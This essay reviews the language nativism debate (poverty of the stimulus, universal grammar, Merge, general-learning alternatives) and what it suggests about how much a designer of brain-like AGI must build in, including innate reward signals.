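# What the language nativism debate implies for innate priors in brain-like AGI

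## What "innate" can mean for a learning system

The debate over language nativism is about how children come to know the grammar of their first language. Nativists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that children start with some knowledge or constraints specific to language. Empiricists hold that a general ability to learn is enough, given the speech that children hear. For decades language has been the leading example in the wider argument over what the human mind contains before experience. Whether children can learn grammar with only a general ability to learn also bears on how much the designer of a brain-like AGI must build in.

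Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form that works by the same main learning and motivational principles as the human brain. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, treats the safe use of such a system as an open technical problem. Byrnes expects it to learn continuously and to plan with an internal model of the world, according to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk. Developers train today's large language models differently.

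Linguistic nativism is the view that humans are born with knowledge or constraints specific to language. Nativists call these innate elements universal grammar. Their view of how much it contains has changed a great deal, as the philosopher Gabe Dupre recounts in *Innateness and Language*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chomsky's early theory held that children are born knowing which grammatical rules are possible and having a method for ranking candidate grammars against the sentences they hear. In the later Minimalist Program, the part specific to language may be a single operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one.

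For Dupre, a linguistic trait is innate only if the learner did not draw its features from the environment and whatever does explain those features is dedicated to language. Many biases meet only one of these conditions. Young children, for example, tend to assume that an object has only one name, so a child who sees a dog beside an unfamiliar animal and hears a request for "the lemur" picks the unfamiliar animal. This bias appears early and may well meet the first condition. But a border collie named Rico drew the same kind of inference, which suggests that the bias belongs to learning in general.

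### Priors and evidence

A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the data. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how a prior and the data combine. For two competing hypotheses it takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before an observation, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

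Chomsky's best-known example concerns English yes/no questions. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, illustrate it with sentences like "The boy is smiling", which becomes "Is the boy smiling?" A child who hears such pairs could infer a structural rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. "The boy is smiling" has only one auxiliary, so both rules predict the same question. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of such sentences would change the odds between the two rules.

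The rules produce different questions from "The boy who is smiling is happy", which has two auxiliaries. The structural rule gives "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", while the linear rule gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", which English speakers reject. Suppose the child would hear the correct form 95% of the time if adults followed the structural rule and 5% of the time if they followed the linear one, to allow for slips of the tongue and mishearing. Each correct question of this kind then favours the structural rule by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

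Now suppose the child starts with a strong leaning the wrong way, with odds of only 1 to 1,000 for the structural rule. One decisive sentence raises the odds to 19 to 1,000, and a second raises them to 361 to 1,000, which still favours the linear rule. A third raises them to 6,859 to 1,000, or nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the structural rule. These numbers are illustrative and assume that each sentence counts as a separate piece of evidence, but a prior and a quantity of data can stand in for each other whatever the values. Even if the starting odds were a thousand times worse, at 1 to 1,000,000, five decisive sentences would be enough.

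However, no amount of data can overcome a prior of zero. In a passage that Perfors and colleagues quote, Chomsky suggested something close to a zero prior for the linear rule, namely that the mind's notation for grammatical rules cannot express "leftmost". A child with that notation could never consider the linear rule, and so would need no decisive sentences to reject it in favour of the structural one. This is a much stronger claim than that children lean towards structure, and evidence that they need some leaning does not establish it.

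The likelihood ratio also depends on which rival the structural rule is compared with. Dupre reports an objection from the linguists Lasnik and Lidz that the decisive sentence rules out "move the first auxiliary" but is compatible with "move any auxiliary". Under that looser rule, the correct form should appear about half the time, so in the example each correct question favours the structural rule by only 95 to 50, or 1.9 to 1. From the same starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the child would need eleven such questions instead of three. The child would eventually reject the looser rule, because the other form it predicts keeps failing to appear. How soon depends on how often children hear such questions, which are rare. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they make up under 0.1% of the sentences in speech to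 children.

A prior need not be innate, because it only has to precede a particular set of data. A child who starts to work out questions at the age of three has already heard many other sentences. Those may have taught the child that English groups words into phrases, which would tilt the odds towards the structural rule before the child hears the first decisive question. More generally, Perfors and colleagues point out that the usual argument shows at most that the child needs some abstract knowledge to reach the right rule. To conclude that this knowledge is innate, one must also show that the child could not have learned it first.

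Few real learners store a list of hypotheses with a probability for each. A neural network, which consists of simple units joined by adjustable connections, does not. But if an engineer trains one only on sentences that fit both rules and then tests it on a sentence with two auxiliaries, its design will influence which answer it gives. The influence of a learner's design on how it generalises is called inductive bias, whether or not anyone can write it down as an explicit prior.

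### Where a bias can sit

A genome can build biases into a brain in much the same places that a programmer can build them into an AI system. Byrnes lists several of these places in *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (revised 2026) and discusses signals for attention and reward in *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026).

| Place | In a brain | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Initial content of the connections | Synapses that encode a rule or concept before any experience | Starting weights that already encode something useful |
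| Large-scale wiring | Which regions connect to one another, to the senses and to the muscles | The network's architecture |
| Learning and inference rules | How synapses change with activity, and how a region turns input into output | The training algorithm and the computation that produces an answer |
| Hyperparameters and their timing | Learning rates that differ between regions and change with age | Settings such as the learning rate, and the schedule on which they change |
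| Signals for attention and reward | Circuits that direct an infant towards faces and speech; drives such as hunger | The reward function and any built-in pull towards certain inputs |

The question rule shows how these differ. Only initial content could give the child the structural rule from the start. A learning rule that favours compact descriptions would have a weaker and more general effect. If phrases help to simplify thousands of other sentences, a learner of this kind may use them everywhere, including in questions. Wiring could make it easy to store nested groups of words and hard to count positions in a string. Timing could matter if the learner mastered short phrases before it had the memory for long sentences. Each of these possibilities would need its own evidence.

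In Bayesian terms, attention affects the data a learner receives rather than its prior. Byrnes cites evidence from newborns that the human brainstem forces attention onto faces and speech sounds. Such a mechanism need not favour one grammatical rule over another, but it increases the number of sentences the infant takes in, so the infant hears the third decisive sentence sooner. The mechanism is innate and arguably dedicated to language, but it contains no grammar, so counting it as linguistic nativism makes nativism much easier to defend and much less interesting.

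*Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996), a book about child development by researchers who modelled it with neural networks, gives an older classification with three levels. Representational constraints fix the fine-grained pattern of connections in the cortex, and so correspond to initial content. Architectural constraints cover the properties of individual neurons, the layout of circuits within a region and the connections between regions. This level includes large-scale wiring, as well as learning rules to the extent that they follow from the properties of the neurons. Timing constraints set when developmental events happen. Attention and reward have no level of their own, although the book's model of imprinting, by which a chick attaches itself to an object, depends on an innate biasing system that works alongside a separate learning system. A separate entry for them is useful in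 AGI design because most of the argument about values concerns reward.

Elman and colleagues reject almost all innate content at the representational level. They argue that research on how vertebrate brains develop makes it highly unlikely that genes specify individual connections in the cortex. If they are right, the representational row of the table is nearly empty for the human cortex. That would seriously undermine the view that universal grammar is a set of stored propositions. It would be less of a problem for current nativists. According to Dupre, most of them treat the innate contribution as a constraint on how a language-specific system can develop, and do not require it to represent anything. Such a constraint might lie in wiring or timing, and the evidence about individual connections would not count against it.

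Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, reviews several rival meanings of "innate", including "fixed in development" and "universal to the species", and settles on "unlearned". Elman (1999) calls an outcome innate when constraints at one or more levels significantly limit it, given the input that the environment normally supplies. The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for producing one, so the bird learns to produce it by trial and error. Under Carruthers's definition, the song is learned and only the standard for judging it is innate, whereas under Elman's the song itself can count as innate because every normal bird will arrive at it. Carruthers's definition is more practical for a designer because it identifies what the designer has to supply.

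No serious party to the dispute defends a blank slate. Carruthers, a nativist, writes that "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn", and empiricists agree. Elman and colleagues call the blank-slate approach doomed and point out that every neural network model has prior constraints of some sort. Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether the innate learning mechanisms are few and general or numerous and specialised.

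A learner can therefore lack an innate grammar without being a blank slate. Perfors and colleagues describe an idealised learner that starts with the ability to represent several forms of grammar, some built from nested phrases and some from plain sequences of words, and to compare them by Bayes' rule. This is a rich endowment, but it includes no initial preference, within language, for nested phrases. Byrnes goes further, defining a system that learns from scratch as one whose outputs are useless to the organism until it has learned within its lifetime. Under this definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 different places would still qualify, although Byrnes doubts that the real one is like that. So the amount of information in the genome does not settle whether grammar is innate, because a long specification might contain no grammar and a short one might contain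 Merge.

### From language to values

The argument from child language to AGI design moves from language to the cortex, then to general competence, and then to values. Each step needs its own support.

The argument from language to cortex starts with grammar because grammar is the leading case for specialised innate knowledge. If a general learner can acquire grammar from what children hear, that case weakens, and it becomes more plausible that the cortex begins without any grammar. But a successful model shows only that such learning is possible. Perfors and colleagues claim no more than that children could infer phrase structure in the way they describe. Determining whether the brain does anything similar requires evidence about the brain.

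The step from the cortex to general competence relies on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all parts of the cortex run much the same learning algorithm. If the areas that handle language run the same algorithm as those that handle vision and planning, a finding about grammar also applies to vision and planning. Byrnes thinks the hypothesis is basically right and likens the visible differences between areas to different settings of one algorithm. The animal cases that Carruthers collects give reason for caution. A Saharan desert ant, for example, wanders in search of food and then heads straight home, because it keeps a running tally of direction and distance. Ants have no cortex, so this case is not evidence against uniformity, but it shows that evolution can produce a learning mechanism specialised for one job. Even if humans learn grammar with a general learner, there could still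 be specialised mechanisms elsewhere in the brain.

The inference from competence to values is the least secure. In machine learning, the same algorithm can become good at chess or Go depending on the reward it receives, and Byrnes similarly attributes much of the difference between what people and squirrels learn to do to their different rewards. In both species, these rewards come from innate drives, genetically specified signals that make some states rewarding and others aversive. A brain-like AGI could therefore learn all its skills, while what it pursues would still depend on signals that a programmer chose.

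Byrnes thinks some of those signals, such as a drive for curiosity, may be necessary for the system to become intelligent. The social instincts behind guilt and sympathy are not necessary for intelligence, and developers would have to work out how they operate before they could include them. The learning algorithm would not stop a company from installing a drive to increase the company's bank balance instead. Byrnes expects these systems to have motivations unlike any human's unless people work to prevent it.

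## The case for innate knowledge of grammar

The main argument for linguistic nativism is that adults know things about their language that they could not have learned from what they heard as children. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The pronunciation "wanna" illustrates it more compactly than yes/no questions do.

English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna", as in "When do you wanna laugh?" and "Who do you wanna meet?" However, when the question is which person should laugh, "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine but "Who do you wanna laugh?" sounds wrong, and nobody tells children about this difference.

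The usual nativist explanation, as Getz sets it out in *Acquiring wanna* (2018), involves words that speakers do not pronounce. "Who do you want to laugh?" starts out as something like "you want who to laugh". When "who" moves to the front, it leaves a silent copy between "want" and "to", which stops them from contracting to "wanna". In "Who do you wanna meet?" the copy comes after "meet", so it does not block the contraction. The same analysis also puts a silent subject of "meet" between "want" and "to", but this one does not block "wanna", so a child would have to tell apart two kinds of silent element.

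### The argument step by step

Yang and colleagues divide the argument into five steps, which apply to "wanna" as follows.

| Step | General claim | In the case of "wanna" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Adults know a particular rule | "Want to" cannot shorten across a silent copy of a question word |
| Hypothesis space | Other rules are possible | "Want to" can always shorten |
| Insufficient evidence | What children hear does not rule out the other rules | Children rarely hear the questions on which the rules differ |
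| Reliable success | Children arrive at the right rule anyway | Speakers grow up to reject "Who do you wanna laugh?" |
| Innate, language-specific bias | Something specific to language must guide children | Children are born with a principle about silent copies |

The last step has to meet both of Dupre's conditions for innateness, so it must establish that children need innate help and, separately, that this help is specific to language.

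Children do seem to hear little evidence of the restriction on "wanna". Getz cites Zukowski and Larsen's search of 700,000 adult utterances, which found only 12 contexts where "wanna" would be ungrammatical. Adults said "wanna" anyway in three of the 12, or 25%. Adults in Getz's own experiment used "wanna" 35% of the time where grammar allows it, so a child who heard it in three of 12 ungrammatical contexts would have little reason to suspect a restriction. Getz also cites Hsu and Chater, who estimated that a learner relying on such contexts would need at least 320 years to learn the restriction.

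The claim that children succeed early has held up less well. Crain and Thornton prompted children aged three to five to ask a puppet questions. The children said "wanna" in 88% of the questions where it was grammatical and 8% of those where it was not, and linguists took this as strong evidence of innate knowledge. Zukowski and Larsen later found that children aged four to seven made errors nearly 50% of the time. Part of the difference came from the prompts. Many of Crain and Thornton's ended on "wants", which may have led children to pause before "to".

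Getz then tested 26 children aged three to seven and found an error rate of 47%, against 2% for adults. The rate fell to 29% in a second experiment that used the most common verbs, still far from adult performance. English speakers eventually learn the restriction, and that still needs explaining. But if children have an innate principle that forbids "Who do you wanna laugh?", it is hard to see why it would have so little effect at age six.

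### Better evidence than "wanna"

Crain and Pietroski, in *Why language acquisition is a snap*, argue that a good poverty-of-the-stimulus argument starts from a principle that explains several facts at once, rather than from isolated oddities. One of their examples concerns the words "any" and "or". "Any" can appear within the phrase that "every" introduces, as in "Every linguist with any brains admires Chomsky", but not in the rest of the sentence, so "Every linguist has any brains" is not good English. "Or" changes its meaning between the same two positions. "Every linguist or philosopher admires Chomsky" means that both groups do, whereas "Everyone admires a linguist or a philosopher" does not mean that everyone admires both.

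The boundary depends on inference. If every linguist sings, then every tall linguist sings, so the phrase after "every" allows a step from a larger group to a smaller one. The rest of the sentence does not allow this step, because if every linguist owns a dog, it does not follow that every linguist owns a brown dog. "Any" sounds natural in contexts that allow the step, and "or" behaves like "and" there. A child who only recorded where each word occurs would have no reason to expect "any" to sound natural in the same contexts where "or" behaves like "and". This argument is stronger than the one from "wanna" because the principle has independent support, although sensitivity to valid inference might belong to reasoning in general.

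Children's mistakes provide another kind of evidence. In Mandarin, the counterpart of "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means that Ted skipped at least one of the two. Dupre reports that children learning Mandarin instead take it to mean that Ted ordered neither, as in English. They cannot have learned this from their parents. Nativists argue that children start with the narrower meaning because they can correct it when they hear an adult use the sentence after Ted ordered one of the dishes, which will happen sooner or later. If they wrongly started with the broader meaning, they would never hear a true sentence that contradicted it. Researchers have found the same pattern in Japanese, Russian and Turkish, but in a Korean study of a related construction, children seemed to choose between meanings at random.

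Deaf children in families that do not sign have almost no language to learn from, yet they invent gesture systems, known as home sign, that share many structural properties with spoken languages. In Nicaragua, such systems developed into a new sign language with the characteristic features of older languages. It is hard to explain these cases by saying that children learn patterns from their input. The cases show that children bring structure of their own, though that structure could come either from how people think or from an innate grammar.

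### Which step each opponent denies

Some opponents dispute what children have to learn. Adele Goldberg and Michael Tomasello, who favour usage-based theories of grammar, describe adult knowledge as a large stock of constructions, or learned pairings of form and meaning. If they are right, children may not need to learn a rule about silent copies. Getz similarly suggests that children may first store "wanna" as a separate verb and notice that it never appears in sentences like "I want you to open it", which are common. They could then learn the restriction on "wanna" without hearing any of the rare questions. But they would still need to be able to analyse sentences into phrases, and Getz's proposal doesn't explain where that ability comes from.

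Others question how large a hypothesis space children must search. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue that languages have changed over generations to suit human learners. If so, the rules that come naturally to a child will usually be the right ones, and the child will never consider many of the alternatives that worry nativists. Dupre objects that this cannot explain home sign or very young languages, which have had no time to adapt.

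The philosopher Fiona Cowie disputes that the evidence is insufficient. In *What Do Babies Know About Language?*, she estimates that a child hears about 7,000 utterances a day, or some 18 million over seven years, and also gets information about what speakers mean and how listeners respond. Cowie adds that nativists underrate children's ability to learn. In an experiment by Jenny Saffran and colleagues, eight-month-olds who had listened to an artificial language for two minutes could pick out its "words" from how likely each sound was to follow another. Crain and Pietroski reply that critics tend to choose easy examples and still need to explain how children could learn the deeper generalisations.

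Tomasello and Cowie also deny that the innate help is specific to language. They accept that children have innate abilities to share attention and understand intentions, but these are useful for much else. An ability that looks like innate knowledge of language may not be specific to it. Infants of one to four months hear a sharp boundary between "b" and "p", although the sounds vary continuously, but Kuhl and Miller found that chinchillas divide similar sounds, "d" and "t", in much the same place as people do.

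Dupre points out that opponents of nativism must show that general learning can explain every piece of grammar children acquire, whereas nativists need only one piece that it cannot explain. But one such piece would establish only a small innate component, and nativists' later, wider claims about the mind required a large one.

### From a language organ to other modules

Chomsky has long described language as something like an organ. In *Three Factors in Language Design*, Chomsky (2005) describes it as roughly comparable to mammalian vision and insect navigation, and suggests that "growth" is a better word than "learning" for how a child acquires it. In his view, experience triggers and shapes this growth, but the organ's own design determines its general course. In a lecture in Mainz, Chomsky (2010) also compared language to the visual and immune systems.

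If language is like an organ, researchers can look for other mental organs. Chomsky adopts the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's view that all animals learn through specialised mechanisms, or "instincts to learn". Language was a good place to start in humans because linguists had explicit theories of what adults know, so they could ask exactly what the input lacked. Some researchers then applied the same form of argument to moral rules. Dupre notes that once a theorist has accepted innate structure in one domain, accepting it in the next seems like a smaller assumption.

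The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea more precise in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A Fodorian module deals with one kind of input, works fast and automatically, and delivers fairly simple outputs. Carruthers lists Fodor's other criteria: a module is innately specified, has its own neural structures, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops in a set sequence. It is also encapsulated, meaning it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them equal.

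Fodor applied this account only to perception and language, and thought that reasoning and planning worked differently. Later theorists such as Carruthers argued that the whole mind is modular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from evolution that the mind has many specialized parts. In *Natural language and natural selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) group language with echolocation in bats rather than with inventions such as writing or the wheel. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), Pinker compares language to the elephant's trunk, a complex organ that only one living group of animals has, and argues against Chomsky that language evolved gradually by natural selection. If selection could produce a complex faculty for grammar, it could presumably produce faculties for other recurring problems. *The Blank Slate*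 (2002) contains what Pinker calls a "tentative but defensible" list of these faculties, which Interconnected's *portions of the mind* (2003) reproduces. The list includes an intuitive physics, which starts from the concept of an object that persists through time, and an intuitive biology, which starts from the idea that living things have a hidden essence.

*So how does the mind work?* (Pinker, 2005) distinguishes Pinker's faculties, which are specialised as bodily organs are, from Fodor's modules, which are encapsulated. A heart is specialised for pumping blood, but it constantly responds to the rest of the body. Evidence that people's intuitions about physics depend on what they know would therefore count against a Fodorian module but not against Pinker's view.

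### How universal grammar shrank

While others extended the model of language to the rest of the mind, Chomsky reduced the innate component of language itself. In the early theory, universal grammar had to be detailed, because a child can manage the choice between whole systems of rules only if innate constraints exclude nearly all of them. Chomsky concedes that this left little hope of explaining how universal grammar evolved, since evolution would have had to supply all those intricate constraints.

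The principles-and-parameters theory of the 1980s recast the child's task as a series of choices. Principles hold for all languages, so no one needs to learn them. Parameters are points on which languages differ in a limited way. One of them determines whether the main word of a phrase comes before or after the words that complete it. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, and a few simple sentences might be enough to tell a child which kind of language it is hearing. With twenty independent yes/no parameters, a child would need to make only 20 decisions to arrive at one of 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, possible grammars.

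This made it easier to explain how people learn grammar, but harder to explain how the innate part evolved. Dupre asks what advantage our ancestors could have gained from an innate parameter for word order. Chomsky nevertheless credits the theory with making a smaller universal grammar possible. Earlier principles referred to particular constructions, such as questions and relative clauses, which exist only in language. The newer ones used more abstract notions that might apply to any efficient computation, such as searching no further than necessary.

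Chomsky (2005) explains a person's language by three factors: genetic endowment, experience, and principles that are not specific to language. These principles include general methods of analysing data, constraints on how organisms develop, and efficient computation. Chomsky aims to explain as much as possible by these principles rather than by genes.

Merge remains central. It takes two items and forms a set, such as {meet, who}, which can then enter into further sets. It can also combine an item from inside a structure with the whole, turning {you, {meet, who}} into {who, {you, {meet, who}}}. This moves the question word to the front and leaves the original "who" behind as the silent copy in the "wanna" analysis, so no separate rule is needed to create that copy. Speakers usually pronounce only one copy, although pronouncing both would help listeners hear where the question word belongs.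 Chomsky takes this as a sign that grammar is organised more for efficient computation than for easy communication.

Merge would also explain why grammatical rules depend on structure. The sets it forms have no left-to-right order, and Chomsky proposes that word order arises only when the speaker converts the structure into sound. If so, the inability to express "leftmost" that he had suggested earlier would follow from this one simple operation, without any special innate knowledge.

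The reduction is incomplete because the child still needs a store of words, a system of concepts and some way to recognise which sounds are speech. Chomsky cites work by Gambell and Yang in which statistical methods failed to find the words in a realistic sample of speech until the researchers added the principle that each word has one main stress. To Chomsky, this principle seems specific to language. Dupre adds that Minimalists have not yet shown that Merge and general principles can explain everything the richer theories explain.

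### Whether a minimal grammar still supports a modular mind

A universal grammar this small gives much weaker support to Pinker's view that evolution fills the mind with detailed specialised knowledge. His argument depends on grammar being complex, because natural selection is the best explanation of intricate biological design. Chomsky suggests that Merge could have come from a slight mutation in one individual. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) argue that if many features are specific to language, natural selection probably shaped them for it, but if language is a minor extension of older abilities, it could be the result of chance. Someone who accepts the minimal account therefore cannot also cite grammar as proof of Pinker's view.

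Language may not still count as a faculty in its own right. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, theorists often don't count an ability as a faculty if it results from a combination of others. If language consists of Merge together with older systems for thought, hearing and movement, then Merge might qualify, but language as a whole would not.

None of this refutes the modular view, since the case for intuitive physics or for navigation in ants rests on separate evidence. But good evidence of a language module in adults would not be enough to support the richer universal grammar, because, as Dupre points out in *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism*, a module may be the result of development rather than its starting point. For example, practised readers recognise words quickly and automatically, although reading is a learned skill.

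### What each version predicts for a brain-like AGI

If the rich version of universal grammar is correct, a brain-like AGI that has only a general learning algorithm and hears as much speech as a child does should make grammatical errors wherever that speech doesn't determine the grammar. To prevent this, its designers would have to build in the principles and parameters, either as initial content or as constraints on how a language system develops. That would be difficult because linguists don't agree on what the principles and parameters are.

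Unlike evolution, an AGI's designers could also give the learner richer input. They could supply far more language than children hear, as developers do for today's language models, or label sentences as ungrammatical. A rich universal grammar would explain how children learn grammar from so little input, but it would not follow that an AGI needs one.

If the minimal version is correct, the designers might need to add only one architectural feature, an operation that joins two representations into a unit and can then apply to that unit. The operation would be part of the rules by which a network computes its outputs, and would require no stored facts about grammar. Some of the remaining constraints might come from the limited memory and computing power of any physical system.

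It is unsettled whether Merge is specific to language, and Chomsky's own proposals suggest that it may not be. Applied repeatedly to a single object, Merge gives 0, {0}, {{0}} and so on, which is enough to define the natural numbers. Chomsky suggests that arithmetic may have arisen from language in this way, though he acknowledges that brain damage can apparently affect the two separately. In a more recent text on chomsky.info (2020), he describes language as fundamentally a system of thought, with communication as only one of its uses. If thought in general depends on Merge, an AGI would need it to reason, even if it never learned to speak, and grammar would require no operation of its own. If Merge serves language alone, a system without it could be good at planning and arithmetic but still fail to learn grammar as children do.

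## The case for a general cortical learner with modest biases

Opponents of universal grammar have to explain how a brain could acquire a grammar without an innate one, and Byrnes's account of the cortex offers an answer. They also have to explain why the world's languages resemble each other. Research on how languages change as each generation learns them from the last offers an answer to that question.

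### Which parts of the brain learn from scratch

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which he thinks learns from scratch, takes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It consists of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* defines these regions broadly, so the cortex includes the hippocampus. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks are active and useful from birth.

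The hippocampus is a good model for what Byrnes has in mind. The ability to recall the past is valuable, but a newborn has almost nothing to recall. Byrnes regards every part of the cortex as a kind of memory. The rest of the cortex stores much richer patterns than a list of events and can query itself, but it is also useless until it has learned something.

He rejects the label "blank slate" because the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the hyperparameters. He also denies that the hypothesis favours nurture over nature. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes them run, so this behaviour needs no cortex. An innate standard can also guide learning, as in his example of a bird learning its song.

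Learning from scratch is a more specific claim than the idea that experience changes the brain. Mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that changes as they win fights and makes them more aggressive. Byrnes likens it to a counter, a fixed mechanism with perhaps one adjustable number. The principles-and-parameters theory similarly describes a child's grammar as a fixed design with a few settings that experience adjusts. If Byrnes is right, the cortex contains no such design at birth, and children have to build the whole grammar.

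### The evidence for an untrained cortex

If the Learning Subsystem starts out useless, anything useful that newborns do without learning it must come from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that structures below the cortex seem to control most of what newborns perceive and do. He also cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond.

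Such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their own. Even when a behaviour is real, the infant may have learned it. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and some learning may happen in the womb. The evidence also concerns movement and perception, not grammar, which no newborn displays. A nativist who thinks, as Chomsky does, that grammar grows in the child could accept that the cortex does little at birth and expect the language system to mature later.

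Byrnes's argument from cortical uniformity is more relevant to language. The adult cortex handles vision, movement, planning and speech. If all of it runs much the same algorithm, learning would explain why its areas end up doing such different things, because one algorithm can acquire different abilities from different inputs and teaching signals. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot. Byrnes sees no comparable explanation if a uniform cortex contains useful knowledge before it learns.

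In support of uniformity, he points out that the older, three-layered type of cortex shades gradually into the six-layered type, as one would expect if both were variants of a single algorithm. An engineer can shrink part of a network step by step and still have a working learner at every stage, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no useful intermediate forms. However, opinions on uniformity differ, and the argument for a general cortical learner depends on it.

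Another argument is that some of the brain's wiring seems to be random at small scales. In several parts of the brain, tiny neurons called granule cells combine incoming signals in many different ways, which gives the next stage a large selection of features to learn from. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of all the neurons in the brain, and Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than one gigabyte specifies the connections of each. Fruit flies have cells with a similar role, and these connect differently even in genetically identical flies. If the mixing is random, the genome cannot encode in advance what any particular granule cell will signal, so the next stage must learn what the signals mean in order to use them.

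This would rule out innate content wherever a region depends on such signals, but many but not all areas of the cortex have granule cells. Byrnes is also less sure about vertebrates than about flies. Random connections, like the evidence Elman and colleagues cite, would count against a grammar stored in individual synapses but not against a bias in wiring or timing.

Byrnes himself is confident mostly because he has spent years assuming that the hypothesis is true and trying to explain facts about psychology and neuroscience on that basis, and he reports that the explanations keep working. This is weaker evidence for other people, because an inventive theorist can often find an explanation that fits.

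Byrnes lists opponents of the view that the cortex learns from scratch, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who favour evolved modules. He also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic programming. Tenenbaum and two co-authors showed that an idealised learner could infer phrase structure without an innate preference for it, so a scientist can doubt that the cortex learns from scratch and still provide some of the best evidence against innate grammar. Among likely supporters, Byrnes names the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who explicitly endorses the view. Byrnes finds it hard to say how many neuroscientists agree, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

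### A guess about language

Language is an obvious challenge for this picture, and in 2019 Byrnes offered what he called his current guess about it. Copying other people, as people do with the use of fire, cannot be the whole explanation, because groups of children can create a grammatical language that no adult around them uses, as they did in Nicaragua. Byrnes suggested three ingredients instead.

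One proposed bias is an innate detector, located outside the cortex, that directs attention to the sound of human speech. The idea comes from a theory of how infants learn to recognise faces, in which a crude detector below the cortex responds to three blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and directs attention to them. The cortex then learns from experience what faces really look like. A speech detector could work in the same way. It cannot help to explain the Nicaraguan case, though, because those children were deaf. Something else must have drawn their attention to gestures, perhaps a more general interest in what other people are trying to communicate.

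Byrnes also raised the possibility that evolution tuned the language areas, setting their hyperparameters so that they can handle taller hierarchies than the rest of the cortex needs to. For example, "The dog that chased the cat that stole the fish" has one clause inside another, and a listener has to keep track of both. If evolution did this tuning for the sake of language, it would meet both of Dupre's conditions for innateness. That would be a small concession to nativism, since the language areas would only do more of what all cortex does.

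The remaining ingredient is Byrnes's suggestion that languages can adapt to the cortical algorithm, so a "grammatical" language may simply be one that uses the kinds of structure the cortex already handles. He thinks that vision also needs nested structure, which many linguists regard as a special feature of grammar. People see that a sheet of paper is part of a notebook, much as they understand that a prepositional phrase is part of a noun phrase. They can also recognise a partly hidden object, much as they recognise a phrase interrupted by an interjection.

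This suggests a reply to Dupre's objection that home sign and very young languages have had no time to adapt to their learners. Their inventors already have a cortex that groups things into parts and wholes, so the first signs they combine may have that structure from the beginning. But the guess doesn't specify which structures the cortex handles easily, so it gives no reason to expect the restriction on "wanna" or the link between "any" and "or", which are the nativists' best evidence.

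### Languages that adapt to the brain

In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) reverse most theorists' question of why the brain is so well suited to learning language. They argue that languages adapt to the brain, because people keep the forms they find easy to learn, say and understand, and tend to lose or alter the others. Over many generations, a language comes to fit its speakers' general biases. This underlies their answer to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is that the rules learners find natural are usually the right ones.

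Word order is a fairly clear example. English speakers usually put a long phrase after a short one, as in "She left on the table every letter that her sister had sent from Lisbon". Japanese speakers prefer to put the long phrase first. Both habits reduce memory load, given where each language puts its verbs, so we don't need an innate rule to explain them.

Other rules look arbitrary, since different patterns would apparently have served communication just as well. "John sees him" cannot mean that John sees himself, and in "He said John won", "he" cannot be John. Nativists conclude from this apparent arbitrariness that such rules belong to universal grammar. Christiansen and Chater suggest that they too may result from general biases in thought, perception, memory and conversation. These rules are a much harder test of that proposal than word order is, because a general bias would have to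 predict the particular pattern that languages show.

Christiansen and Chater argue against universal grammar on evolutionary grounds. Pinker and Bloom had proposed that natural selection could favour even arbitrary rules if everyone in a community shared them. Two modems, for example, need the same settings to communicate, although many other settings would have worked equally well. Christiansen and Chater reply that separate teams of engineers would not arrive at the same settings by chance. Once human groups had dispersed, selection should have adapted each to its own language, as it adapted Darwin's finches to their own islands, producing several universal grammars rather than one. Languages also change far faster than genes, so a rule would probably have disappeared from the language before selection could finish building it in.

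This argument works well against a detailed universal grammar that evolved to match existing languages. It has less force against Merge, because Chomsky supposes that Merge appeared by mutation and does not describe it as an adaptation to a language people already spoke. Christiansen and Chater also reject origins of that kind, but for other reasons.

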